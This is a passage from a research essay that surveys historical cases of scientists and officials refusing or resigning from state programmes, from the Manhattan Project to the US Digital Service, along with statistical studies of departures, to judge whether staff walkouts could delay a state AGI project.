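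All three sums are correct, but only 15% of the voters chose what the Army was about to do. The other 85% stated only a preference for something else. Daniels did not ask whether anyone would stop working if the government chose differently, so the poll gave the leaders no reason to expect a walkout.

### What a refusal could have delayed

If all of the roughly 150 people who signed the petition had stopped work on July 17, they probably would not have delayed the bombing of Hiroshima by a day. Los Alamos had just tested the plutonium bomb successfully, parts of the uranium bomb were already at sea, and industrial operators were running the plants that made more material.

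A refusal in the summer of 1944 could have set the project back much more, but how much depends on which bomb it affected. In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, Groves (1945) explained in April 1945 that the uranium bomb would use the gun method, which fires one piece of uranium into another. He expected to have the first uranium bomb around August 1, without a full test, and the second before the end of the year. The gun method could not work for plutonium, because stray neutrons would make the bomb fizzle. Plutonium needed implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of the metal until it is dense enough to explode.

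Implosion was still unsolved in 1944. The main difficulty, discussed in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (Sherwin and Rotblat, 1989), was shaping the explosives into lenses that would make the plutonium sphere collapse evenly. If the few specialists working on this had walked out together, they could have delayed the plutonium bomb by months. The bombing of Hiroshima would still have gone ahead, because the date of the uranium bomb depended mainly on how fast the Oak Ridge plants could enrich uranium. But on Groves's timetable, no second bomb would have been ready for Nagasaki on August 9, and perhaps none until late in the year.

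The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded after the war that, even without the atomic bombs, Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1, when the Allies planned to invade. Historians still dispute this. If the survey was right, delaying both bombs by three months might have prevented their use. But to delay the uranium bomb, the objectors would have needed help from workers in the enrichment plants, most of whom did not know what they were making.

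The history of Gest's own research group shows how quickly scientists could lose their leverage. In September 1944 the group began supplying Los Alamos with a radioactive isotope of barium for experiments on how the bomb would detonate. The chemists had to extract it by remote control with almost no suitable equipment, so they would have been hard to replace. Los Alamos had other ways to study implosion, however, and nobody can say how long a refusal would have delayed the work. By July 1945, when members of the same research division strongly supported the petition, Los Alamos had already tested a complete plutonium bomb.

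Few of the scientists had wanted to refuse in 1944, when Germany was still fighting. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the time they had a strong reason to object, they had lost most of their power to delay anything. Staff on a state AGI project could be in the same position if they learned of an override only after the training run had finished.

The leaders also had a lot to lose by conceding. Byers quotes Groves's record of a conversation with the under secretary of war in March 1945, when Germany was close to defeat. Groves said that flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that they would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race. A threatened walkout would have swayed them only if they had expected it to do more damage than conceding.

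### The one who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived at Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944 and left at the end of the year. He did not publish his reasons until 1985, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* persuaded him to write about them. In *Rotblat Account*, he says he joined only because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, which was then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, talked to him about the danger of a postwar nuclear arms race. When it became clear late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, Rotblat asked to leave.

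The intelligence staff had to approve Rotblat's release, and they had a thick file on him. According to the file, he planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, for reasons unrelated to the project. His superior, James Chadwick, had approved the meetings, but they still broke a security rule. Other details were easy to disprove because the agents had attached dates to them, and the head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless. He still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The cover story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and a box with all his papers disappeared on the way to New York.

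Rotblat's departure was a very weak check on the project. He was one physicist among many, and others could continue his measurements. Because he had been ordered to keep silent about his reasons, his colleagues heard only that he missed his wife. Someone at Los Alamos who would have left if one other person had done so first would not have known there was an example to follow.

Rotblat thought most scientists there were content to let others decide how to use their work. Of those with doubts, many wanted to see whether the bomb would work and meant to join the debate about its use after the test. Others accepted that the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

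The project may have partly pushed Rotblat out, though popular accounts often call him the only scientist who left on moral grounds. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein reports this argument from Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown. Rotblat had refused to take British citizenship, and Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris and see their old boss, a known Communist. Chadwick could make his life easier by removing the non-British members of his team. Rotblat himself cautioned that his account left out personal matters, which he said were not unimportant. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, adds that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner, so the news about Germany probably influenced him more than the remark about the Soviet Union.

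None of this makes Rotblat's moral reasons insincere, since he could have held them even if Chadwick welcomed his request to leave. The claim that he was the "only" scientist to leave for moral reasons is harder to defend. The Army hid his motive from the public for forty years, and it could have hidden another scientist's in the same way.

Other scientists never joined. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to work on the bomb, and Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* takes its title from her reply. Isidor Rabi declined to be Oppenheimer's associate director, as Truthout's *thoughts on making the bomb* recounts, though he still visited Los Alamos as an adviser. Refusing at the start was easier than leaving, because neither had yet learned the project's secrets. But it disrupted the project less, because Groves could fill their posts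 before anyone depended on their work.

### How the Army contained dissent

Compartmentalization, which the Army had designed against spies, was also its best protection against dissent, because it kept most of the workforce from knowing enough to object. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) argues that this left few people at any site who could even consider signing the petition. That was true of the plant workers but less so of the research staff. Gest calls it a "ridiculous mythology" that only a handful of leading scientists and officers knew what was going on.

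The bigger obstacle for the researchers was not knowing what their colleagues thought, the "pluralistic ignorance" that Granovetter described. Byers reports that the Army ordered younger scientists in Chicago to meet only in twos and threes. They held seminars anyway, but one of them, John Simpson, later recalled that he had not known Franck and Szilard were already deeply involved in the same questions.

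Officers and managers stopped the petition site by site as it spread. Wigner took a copy to Oak Ridge, where it gathered signatures quickly until the military authorities banned further circulation, saying that it breached security by implying that a bomb was nearly ready. At Los Alamos, Teller decided not to circulate it. Many years later he told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics. But Teller's letter to Szilard at the time gave his own reasons and did not mention Oppenheimer, so the later account may flatter him. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea of the petition but thought the military had already made its decision.

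Groves had kept Szilard under surveillance and was looking for a way to punish him. On July 4, Szilard told colleagues that they could protest without risking their liberty. The same day, Groves asked Lindemann what Szilard had told him when they met in 1943. If Szilard had revealed anything secret, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Groves got no further because Lindemann remembered Szilard as discreet "to the point of brusqueness".

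The Army could also use the draft. Rossi Lomanitz, a young physicist at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley and a former student of Oppenheimer's, was active in left-wing politics and in a union for scientists and engineers. In the summer of 1943, shortly after Lawrence had promoted him, he lost his draft deferment. Oppenheimer protested that this was a serious mistake and that nobody else at Berkeley could do the job, but Lomanitz was drafted anyway.

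Lomanitz had not refused any work, so his case does not show how the Army would have responded to a refusal. But security officers were evidently willing to lose someone his managers considered hard to replace. Any American of draft age who thought of resigning also risked being drafted. The government has not used that threat since it ended the draft in the 1970s. Rotblat had a much better alternative because he was a foreigner with a laboratory to return to in Liverpool. Some of the project's scientists, including at least two who signed the petition, were already soldiers and could not resign at all.

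After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret, and it stayed secret until 1958. The officer who told Szilard about the classification guessed that Groves did not want readers to conclude that dissension had slowed the work. The Army cut the Franck Report before allowing it to appear in 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that several of the cuts had no technical justification. One sentence, which a censor had both typed over and inked out, appears to have warned that other countries might come to see the United States as a new Germany.

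The petition's signers suffered for it later, though it is hard to say how much. Lists in the Army's files, apparently from late 1945 and late 1946, sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says that few signers kept working in the weapons industry, because many could not get a security clearance and others still objected to the work. Those who stayed away by choice were not being punished, and nobody seems to have counted them.

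After the war, the scientists left in large numbers. Time reported in early 1946 that almost all of them had walked out on the Army's project and on Groves, whom most regarded as a tactless and secretive militarist. Many were evidently willing to leave, but they waited until leaving could no longer affect the use of the bomb against Japan.

Groves had also waited to remove people he distrusted. In November 1946 he wrote to David Lilienthal, who was about to take over the atomic programme as head of a new civilian commission. In the letter, which Wellerstein prints, Groves admits that he had cleared some people for wartime work despite considerable doubts about their loyalty, generally because their knowledge was vital to the project. Wellerstein thinks he probably meant people like Szilard. With the bomb built and the FBI available to investigate, Groves saw no reason why Lilienthal could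 not get rid of them. Lilienthal replied that Groves could hardly have thought them very dangerous, since he had kept many of them on for more than a year after Hiroshima. Groves answered that removing people took time.

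## Scientists who refused or left state programmes after 1945

Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists could return to a university after the war. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist in Moscow, had much less freedom. He had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years when he visited the Soviet Union in August 1934, and the authorities refused to let him leave. He then had to wait two years to resume his research (Kozhevnikov, 1991, *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*).

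### Kapitsa asks to be released

By 1945 Kapitsa was running much of the Soviet oxygen industry as well as his own institute, and he wrote regularly to Stalin. In August, after Hiroshima, the government set up a Special Committee to speed up work on a Soviet bomb. Lavrenty Beria, the former chief of the secret police, headed it. Only two of its nine members were scientists, Kapitsa and the research director, Igor Kurchatov.

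Kapitsa wrote to Stalin twice that autumn, asking to leave the committee. In October he complained that Beria did not respect scientists, and in November he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but cannot read the score. He wanted the project to follow one plan under one leader, and proposed requiring a scientist's signature on administrators' orders, which would have given scientists a formal veto.

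Neither of Kapitsa's letters objected to the bomb itself. Kozhevnikov suspects that the request to resign was partly rhetoric and that Kapitsa really wanted more control over the project. Kapitsa had complained that he felt responsible for everything but had no power to do things his way.

Stalin let Kapitsa go in December. Meeting his demands would have meant giving a scientist part of Beria's authority, while losing him did the project little harm. Kurchatov was pursuing several routes to a bomb at once, and the project's managers gave similar tasks to two separate groups. Kapitsa thought this wasteful, but it meant that the project could continue if it lost one group. Kozhevnikov suggests that Beria may also have wanted to keep the scientists dependent on him. The project did not need an original design either. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the bomb that the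 Soviet Union tested in 1949 was basically a copy of the American plutonium bomb, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on the plans.

Kapitsa was punished eight months later, officially for reasons unrelated to the bomb. In April 1946 a state commission examined his latest oxygen equipment and found only slight defects. The government then ordered a wider review and added three engineers Kapitsa regarded as scientific opponents. That review went against him, and in August he lost the oxygen job and his institute. Stalin had recently written to Kapitsa about a possible meeting, and Kapitsa's former assistant, Pavel Rubinin, believed the letter prompted Beria to act.

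Kapitsa retreated to his country house, where he did experiments that needed little equipment. He kept a university post until 1950, and apparently lost it because he missed the celebrations of Stalin's seventieth birthday. After Beria's arrest in 1953 he wrote to the new leaders asking for his old status back, and in 1955 he became director of his institute again.

### Landau does as little as possible

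Lev Landau, the leading theorist at Kapitsa's institute, stayed on the weapons programme and did calculations for it. The secret police had already jailed him once, before the war. Much of the evidence about his attitude comes from a KGB report of December 1957, which the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) gives in an unverified English translation. The KGB compiled the report from informers and listening devices in order to show that Landau was disloyal, so it may exaggerate his resistance.

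According to the report, Landau, who called himself "an educated slave", was determined in 1952 to do as little weapons work as possible. He thought a sensible person should keep away from such work but had to refuse it "very carefully". In January 1953, at the height of Stalin's campaign against Jews, he told a friend that he would do only pure science if he were not Jewish. He said that secret work gave him some influence.

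The KGB report describes a meeting in March 1955 at which a minister, Avraami Zavenyagin, tried to bring Landau back to secret work. Landau avoided returning by agreeing to occasional consultations, then told an informer that there would be none. Zavenyagin was friendly throughout, which is hard to imagine under Beria. The KGB linked Landau's withdrawal partly to his wish to travel abroad, which secret work made harder. The report does not mention the popular story that Landau quit as soon as Stalin died in March 1953.

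Nobody knows how much Landau's reluctance delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, or whether it did. A KGB report says that he carried out his assigned tasks in good faith. If the KGB, with microphones in his home, could not settle whether he was holding back, his managers probably could not either. This uncertainty kept him safe, but it also meant he could not use his reluctance to bargain with them.

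### Joliot-Curie loses his post

Frédéric Joliot-Curie could say openly what Landau said in private. He had shared a Nobel Prize with his wife, Irène, and after the war he became the leading scientist at France's new atomic energy commission, where he supervised construction of the country's first reactor. He was also a Communist, which was unremarkable in France just after the liberation but became awkward as the Cold War set in.

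On April 5, 1950, Frédéric Joliot-Curie told a Communist Party congress that Communist scientists would never give their science to a war against the Soviet Union. According to the American Institute of Physics, he told friends that if the government didn't fire him after that, he didn't know what more it needed. The government removed him on April 28, and his wife, Irène, lost her own post as a commissioner a few months later.

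The speech was probably not the only cause. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) describes a growing lobby for a French bomb, which Joliot-Curie opposed. It also cites the historian Lawrence Scheinman's speculation that French ministers feared losing American aid if they kept him. The American press had been attacking France's "Communist" reactor since 1948.

Frédéric Joliot-Curie's refusal had two weaknesses as a means of pressure. He tied it to loyalty to the Soviet Union, so people who shared his dislike of nuclear weapons but distrusted Moscow had little reason to join him. He also announced it before France had a bomb project, so the government could replace him before it needed anything he might withhold. France later built gas-cooled graphite reactors instead of the heavy-water type he had favoured. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had insisted that France would never develop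 nuclear weapons, but it tested its first bomb in 1960, two years after his death.

### Bethe refuses, then returns

President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Two weeks later Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote to Gordon Dean of the Atomic Energy Commission. *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the letter, in which Bethe called the weapon morally wrong and bad for national security and said he could not "in good conscience" work on it. He had a professorship at Cornell, so refusing did not threaten his living. Some other physicists also stayed away from the project.

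Bethe's refusal lasted only a few months. When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, he agreed to join the project, hoping to prove that the hydrogen bomb would not work. Edward Teller's original design proved impractical, but early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, and Bethe played a key part in developing it. He had objected to the bomb on moral grounds while also doubting that it would work. By 1952 that doubt was gone, and he thought the weapon was inevitable whether or not he took part.

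At the 1954 hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, the lawyers asked whether the American hydrogen bomb programme had been delayed. Bethe said he did not think so (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He explained that there was no clear technical programme to follow in January 1950, and that new calculations soon undermined the optimism of the previous autumn. Bethe had an interest in this answer, because he had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. But the history of the design supports him. More physicists could have done the calculations sooner and might have exposed the flaws in Teller's first design earlier, but they would still have needed the idea that replaced that design.

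Bethe also tried persuasion from inside. In September 1952 he asked Dean to postpone the first full test, which the commission had scheduled for November 1, three days before a presidential election. He worried that politicians would use the result in the campaign and that the public would come to think the country was invincible. He wanted a delay until at least November 5, and preferably until the 15th. He estimated that even a month's delay would make almost no difference to the programme. The test went ahead on November 1; the government would not make even a small concession to a valued scientist who had not threatened to leave.

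### The Göttingen eighteen

In West Germany, eighteen scientists refused together. On April 5, 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer played down tactical nuclear weapons, which his government wanted for its new army. Several of the country's nuclear physicists had already raised the matter privately with the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, but considered those talks a failure, according to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*. A week after Adenauer's remarks, the eighteen went to the newspapers.

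In their declaration, which the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto* gives in English, the eighteen signers explained that a single tactical weapon could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. They asked West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind and said that none of them would help make, test or use such weapons, though they wanted to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy. Four of the signers were Nobel laureates, including Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg.

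Adenauer was furious, and alarmed about the election due in September. He met the protesters and agreed on a joint statement that softened their message. He also promised not to acquire nuclear weapons for some months, though he had no decision to make in that period. He then won the election with 50.2% of the vote. In March 1958 his party's majority in parliament resolved to equip the army with "the most modern weapons", which opened the way to nuclear ones.

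West Germany never acquired its own bomb, and people still disagree about how much credit the physicists deserve. On the fiftieth anniversary of their declaration, the German Physical Society claimed in *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007) that the debate they started did much to make the government drop its plans. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, calls such claims a clear exaggeration and finds that the declaration influenced government policy for a few months at most. Secret talks with France and Italy about producing a bomb together continued until Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and broke them off. Washington did not want an independent German bomb either. Sachse (2016), in *Die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft und die Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (1955–1984)*, also gives more weight to the allies' reservations than to the scientists' protest.

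Lorenz and Sachse have the stronger case, because the allies' role is much better documented than any change of mind in Bonn. The army also got much of what Adenauer had wanted. By 1963 it had launchers for American warheads, though it needed American consent to use the warheads. No German physicist had to build anything for that arrangement, so the eighteen could not obstruct it by refusing to work. Their refusal would have mattered more if the joint project with France and Italy had survived. An AGI project's staff would have a similar problem if their government could get a finished model from an ally or a company.

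The declaration changed the public debate. It filled the front pages and made nuclear weapons an issue in the parties' election programmes, and a national protest movement followed in 1958. Lorenz points out that some of the same scientists had signed a similar appeal two years earlier, which attracted little notice. An election and a careless remark by the chancellor helped the later declaration get attention.

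Signing did the eighteen little harm. In an English summary, *Protest of the physicists* (2011), Lorenz concludes that they all gained prominence and reputation, and that they were motivated by interests in science policy as well as moral responsibility. They never managed another joint action. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the declaration's main author, drafted a statement on civil defence in 1958 and tried again with one on security policy in 1961, but both attempts failed. Hahn kept his distance from the 1958 protest movement because he did not want people to associate his research organization with the left. Lorenz thinks the group could not unite without another provocation like Adenauer's.

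### The boycott of Star Wars

American scientists tried a much larger refusal in 1985. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme for shooting down Soviet missiles, partly with weapons in space. When its managers sought university partners, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept" SDI money. They called the programme ill-conceived and dangerous, and said that a reliable defence of the whole population was not technically feasible. They also warned that the involvement of well-known universities would make the programme more respectable, which could help it win votes in Congress.

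By May 1986 the organizers had counted about 6,500 signatures. About 3,700 came from professors and senior researchers, and most of the rest came from graduate students. The signers included more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a computing advisory panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme, giving up a fee of $1,000 a day. He argued in a set of short essays that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust the system's software, because it would have to work the first time, during a nuclear attack that nobody could realistically rehearse. He had worked on military software for years and did not object to weapons research in general, which made him hard to dismiss as a pacifist. The panel continued without him and concluded that the software was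 feasible if the designers made the system less centralized.

The SDI programme office replied to the boycott that it had far more university proposals than it could pay for. This was a fair answer on staffing, since most of the money went to companies and government laboratories, where the pledge had little support. Many signers worked in fields that SDI did not need and would never have applied for its money. Scientists also joined the pledge one at a time, so the programme could keep recruiting those who had not signed. Its budget roughly doubled from $1.4 billion in 1985 to about $2.8 billion in 1986, then grew more slowly for the rest of the decade.

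The boycott may have had more effect in Congress, which regularly gave Reagan much less than he asked for. Opponents could quote thousands of physicists. But legislators also worried about a large deficit, and many feared that testing the weapons would break the 1972 treaty on missile defence. In 1987 the American Physical Society reported that it would take at least a decade of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could do the job. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and two years later the Clinton administration gave up the original goal. It is hard to separate the boycott's effect from the effects of these other factors.

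### Twenty-one people leave together

The US Digital Service was a team of engineers and designers in the White House who repaired government websites and databases. In January 2025 President Trump turned it into the US DOGE Service, the base for Elon Musk's campaign to cut the federal government. The new managers dismissed about 40 people in February. Later that month, 21 of the roughly 65 who remained resigned in a joint letter. They wrote that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems, put Americans' sensitive data at risk or dismantle public services.

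This was close to the coordinated walkout that the threshold model describes, and about a third of the remaining staff took part. Those who left had little bargaining power because the leaders did not want to keep them. Musk called them political holdovers and said they would have lost their jobs anyway. DOGE had brought in its own engineers, and it needed access to the databases far more than it needed the people who had maintained them. In June the Supreme Court allowed DOGE to see Social Security records while a legal challenge continued.

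Musk left the government at the end of May, and by November the head of the federal personnel office was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a centralized body. The resignations may have added to DOGE's bad press. But Musk had also fallen out with Trump, and cabinet secretaries had taken back control of their own staff.

### Refusals that left no trace

Histories like these over-represent famous people and public gestures. We know of Landau's evasions because the KGB bugged his home and a dissident later copied the file. A less prominent physicist who pleaded ill health or turned down a job would rarely appear in any archive. Nobody knows how many such people there were, so we can't work out how often refusal slowed a programme.

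A scientist's fame also distorts the surviving accounts. The New York Review of Books recalls that Kapitsa had a reputation in the West for refusing to work on the bomb, although he was also rumoured to be the Soviet "atom tsar". His letters, published in full only in 1989, fit neither story.

Successful threats to resign may be the hardest cases to find. If a minister drops a plan because the chief scientist has privately threatened to leave, the minister has good reason to give another explanation, and the scientist no longer has a reason to resign. Failed threats are therefore probably overrepresented in the public record. The cases above can show how governments managed without particular people, but not how often leaders gave way before anyone resigned.

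Delays are just as hard to attribute to the loss of a scientist. France first tested a bomb ten years after it removed Joliot-Curie in 1950, but at the time of his removal the government was only beginning to consider a bomb, and ministers argued for much of the decade about whether to build one.

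## Statistical studies and surveys of departure, defection and willingness to refuse

Statistical studies partly avoid the problem of unrecorded refusals by defining a group in advance and counting everyone in it. These groups have been university scientists, senior officials and people in eroding democracies, so applying the results to a state AGI project always takes some guesswork.

### What a department loses with its scientists

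To measure how losing scientists affects a laboratory, economists look for natural experiments, events that remove people for reasons unrelated to how well their work was going. Comparing laboratories that lost people with laboratories that kept them would be misleading, because good scientists tend to leave places that are already in decline, and poor results after a departure may have the same cause as the departure.

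Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used two events to compare the value of scientists with that of buildings and equipment. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents, which emptied some university departments and barely affected others. Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings, also unevenly.

When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how widely output typically varies) and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Losing star scientists lowered output the most.

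In German science of that period, people mattered about four times as much as buildings. The ratio may be very different for AI, because a frontier training run needs a data centre full of scarce chips, while a mathematician in 1935 needed a desk and a library. If the government controls the chips, researchers who leave cannot take them along. But a bigger data centre also makes the few people who can run it more valuable, since idle chips produce nothing.

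Leaders in a race want to know how many months a walkout would delay them, which is also hard to work out from Waldinger's result, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in a department's output. They also wouldn't care much about the long run, because a government that expects to have AGI next year may be happy to accept weaker research for decades afterwards.

The war in Ukraine offers more recent figures, but they are much harder to interpret. Ganguli and Waldinger's *War and Science in Ukraine* found that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10% fewer papers. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, 22% of the top universities had suffered physical destruction, and collaborations with Russian scientists had dropped by more than 40%. Because these disruptions happened together, nobody can say how much of the 10% drop was due to scientists leaving.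 Some of the papers published after the invasion must also have reported work done before it.

### When one star disappears

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the loss of individual scientists. Among 10,349 elite American life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes, they found 248 who had died at 67 or younger while still active in research. They excluded 136 whose deaths colleagues could have anticipated, since those colleagues might have adjusted beforehand. That left 112 scientists who died suddenly and their 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties.

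The study matched almost every coauthor with a scientist of similar career age and publication record whose star collaborator had not died. If the two groups' output had followed similar trends until the death and then diverged, the death was the likely cause. The bereaved coauthors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals they published in, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

If the output of the people left behind in an AGI project also fell by 8%, a job that should take twelve months would take about thirteen. The delay would probably be smaller at first, because the fall in coauthors' independent work became statistically significant only three to four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it takes time to exhaust a star's last insights, and that a scientist may not feel the loss until the next grant application. An AGI project would have no grant cycle,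 but it too could go on using a departed researcher's ideas for a while.

However, these figures leave out most of what a project would lose. They measure the coauthors' output, so they barely count the star's own lost work. Most of the collaborations had also ended before the star died. On average, the pair had last published together about nine years before the death, and only about 12% of the coauthors worked in the same place as the star. An engineer who leaves in the middle of a training run differs greatly from a former coauthor in another city.

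The study is more useful on what coauthors lose when they lose a star. The closest and most recent collaborators did only slightly worse than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that the star's skills were not the main loss. Coauthors also did no worse when the star had links to the committees that award grants, which suggests that the loss of connections doesn't explain the damage either. Losses were larger for coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's, and for those whose star was more heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that coauthors mainly lost a source of ideas.

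The damage from a walkout depends partly on its timing. A project that still needs a new idea could suffer badly from losing the person most likely to have it, as the American hydrogen bomb programme might have if Ulam and Teller had stayed away in 1950. But leaders are most tempted to override a veto when a powerful model is nearly ready, and by then the project may need fewer ideas and more people who can keep a training run going. Coauthors' publication records are very weak evidence of how hard those people are to replace.

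Losing a leading scientist can even open a field to newcomers. After the deaths of 452 eminent biomedical scientists, researchers who had not worked in their fields before began to publish there, and their contributions were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. A government might hope for a similar effect after its most prominent researchers quit, but it would need outsiders with the right skills who were willing to join. Unlike a death, a resignation over safety might discourage those people by raising doubts about the work.

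The dismissals Waldinger studied resemble a joint walkout more closely than these deaths do, because a department could lose several colleagues at once. But the Nazi government chose whom to dismiss, mostly by ancestry and politics, while people who resign decide for themselves to leave. Those who care most about safety may not be the ones the project most needs.

### What happened to officials who resigned in protest

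Research output cannot show whether leaders change their minds when people leave. The political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck came closer to that question in their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, which surveyed senior American and British officials who had resigned during the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticized the government publicly, clearly and by name at any time from six months before leaving to two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports their main figures:

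| | Share of the country's resigners | Later regained an equal or higher post |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in protest | 8.7% | 3% |
| United States, quietly | 91.3% | 20% |
| Britain, in protest | 53.8% | 45.2% |
| Britain, quietly | 46.2% | 41.7% |

If returns to lower posts are included, 11.8% of the American protesters went back into government, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly. Weisband and Franck blamed an American ethic of "team play", under which people were punished for speaking out. A British minister who resigned kept a seat in Parliament, and with it an income, a platform and a chance of office under the next prime minister. Weisband and Franck proposed a constitutional amendment to fill the Cabinet with sitting members of Congress, so that American officials would have the same fallback.

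The groups may have been very small. The American percentages are consistent with as few as 34 protesters, only one of whom returned to an equal post. The British percentages are consistent with 42 protesters and 36 quiet resigners, in which case one or two careers account for the whole difference between those two groups. The gap between the two countries is too large to explain by small group size, but Shapiro had other objections. A protester might have stayed out of government because the other party won the next election, or because he no longer wanted a job there. Thomas Jefferson, who left Washington's Cabinet in 1793, would count as a quiet resigner under the book's definition, although he was helping to build the opposition party that eventually defeated the policies he disliked.

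For a state AGI project, the bigger limitation is that these percentages describe the officials' careers and do not measure how often the policy changed. Weisband and Franck thought a public resignation did some good even when it failed to change the policy, because it informed voters, but a safety engineer who resigns over a training run mostly wants the run to stop.

One of their cases began with leaders overriding a safeguard. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered Elliot Richardson, the attorney general, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, who was demanding tapes of White House conversations. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would not fire Cox without cause. He resigned, and so did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. The next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The press named the episode the Saturday Night Massacre.

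The resignations failed immediately as an attempt to withhold labour, because Nixon needed only one person to sign a letter and the third official he asked was willing. But they helped start a political crisis in which Nixon gave up the tapes, a new special prosecutor took over, and the House began an impeachment inquiry. Nixon resigned the following August. Shapiro partly credits the two officials who resigned for this outcome, along with Bork, who kept the prosecutor's office running and appointed Cox's successor.

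Bork later told Congress that he had also thought about resigning. He expected that nearly all of the department's senior officials would then leave, crippling the department. According to Bork, Richardson and Ruckelshaus both advised him to stay if he was prepared to fire Cox. He had an obvious interest in telling the story this way. If he was right, a mass walkout was possible, and Richardson and Ruckelshaus preferred to prevent it because they cared about the department they were leaving. Senior staff on an AGI project might feel the same, especially if they thought a project that had lost much of its staff would be more dangerous than a disobedient one.

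The crisis also depended on everyone knowing what had happened. Reporters had the story that evening, and Congress was already investigating. If the director and deputy of a secret project resigned over a forbidden training run, the third person in line could start the run before anyone outside heard of a dispute.

### Refusing to cooperate and speaking out

Pinckney and Trilling (2025) compare what insiders do more systematically in *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding*. They drew a random sample of periods of democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens courts, elections and other limits on its power. For each period, they recorded what protest campaigns did and how people in four kinds of institution that the government relied on responded. A random sample is better than a collection of famous cases here because it includes periods when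 nobody resisted or resistance failed.

When insiders refused to cooperate, they succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 33% for verbal protest. Protest was still far more common, with verbal and physical protest together making up 57% of the 293 tactics in the data. Pinckney and Trilling also found that when outsiders trying to win insiders over relied mainly on quiet outreach to an institution, it moved towards democracy about 39% of the time. Campaigns that relied mainly on pressure did worse than no campaign at all.

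The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 39% measures how often outsiders changed an institution's loyalties, while the 67% measures how often an insider's tactic succeeded. If outreach is what leads insiders to refuse, its low success rate doesn't make it less useful than refusal. Loyalty shifts are also rare, so the percentages are based on few examples, and several of the 293 tactics could belong to the same crisis.

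Pinckney and Trilling treat their results as correlations. One reason to take that seriously is that only some people have anything to withhold. A judge can decline to enforce an order, whereas a bishop can usually only condemn it. If judges succeed more often than bishops, the reason may be their position. An AI safety researcher who refuses to write an evaluation that no one was relying on shouldn't expect the 67% to apply.

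The other problem is that officials may refuse most often when the leader is already losing. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) describes how people desert a government partly because they think it is weak or expect others to desert it. The article cites the growing number of resignations by federal prosecutors in Minneapolis as an example of one departure leading to others, but warns that a more loyal successor may take over each post.

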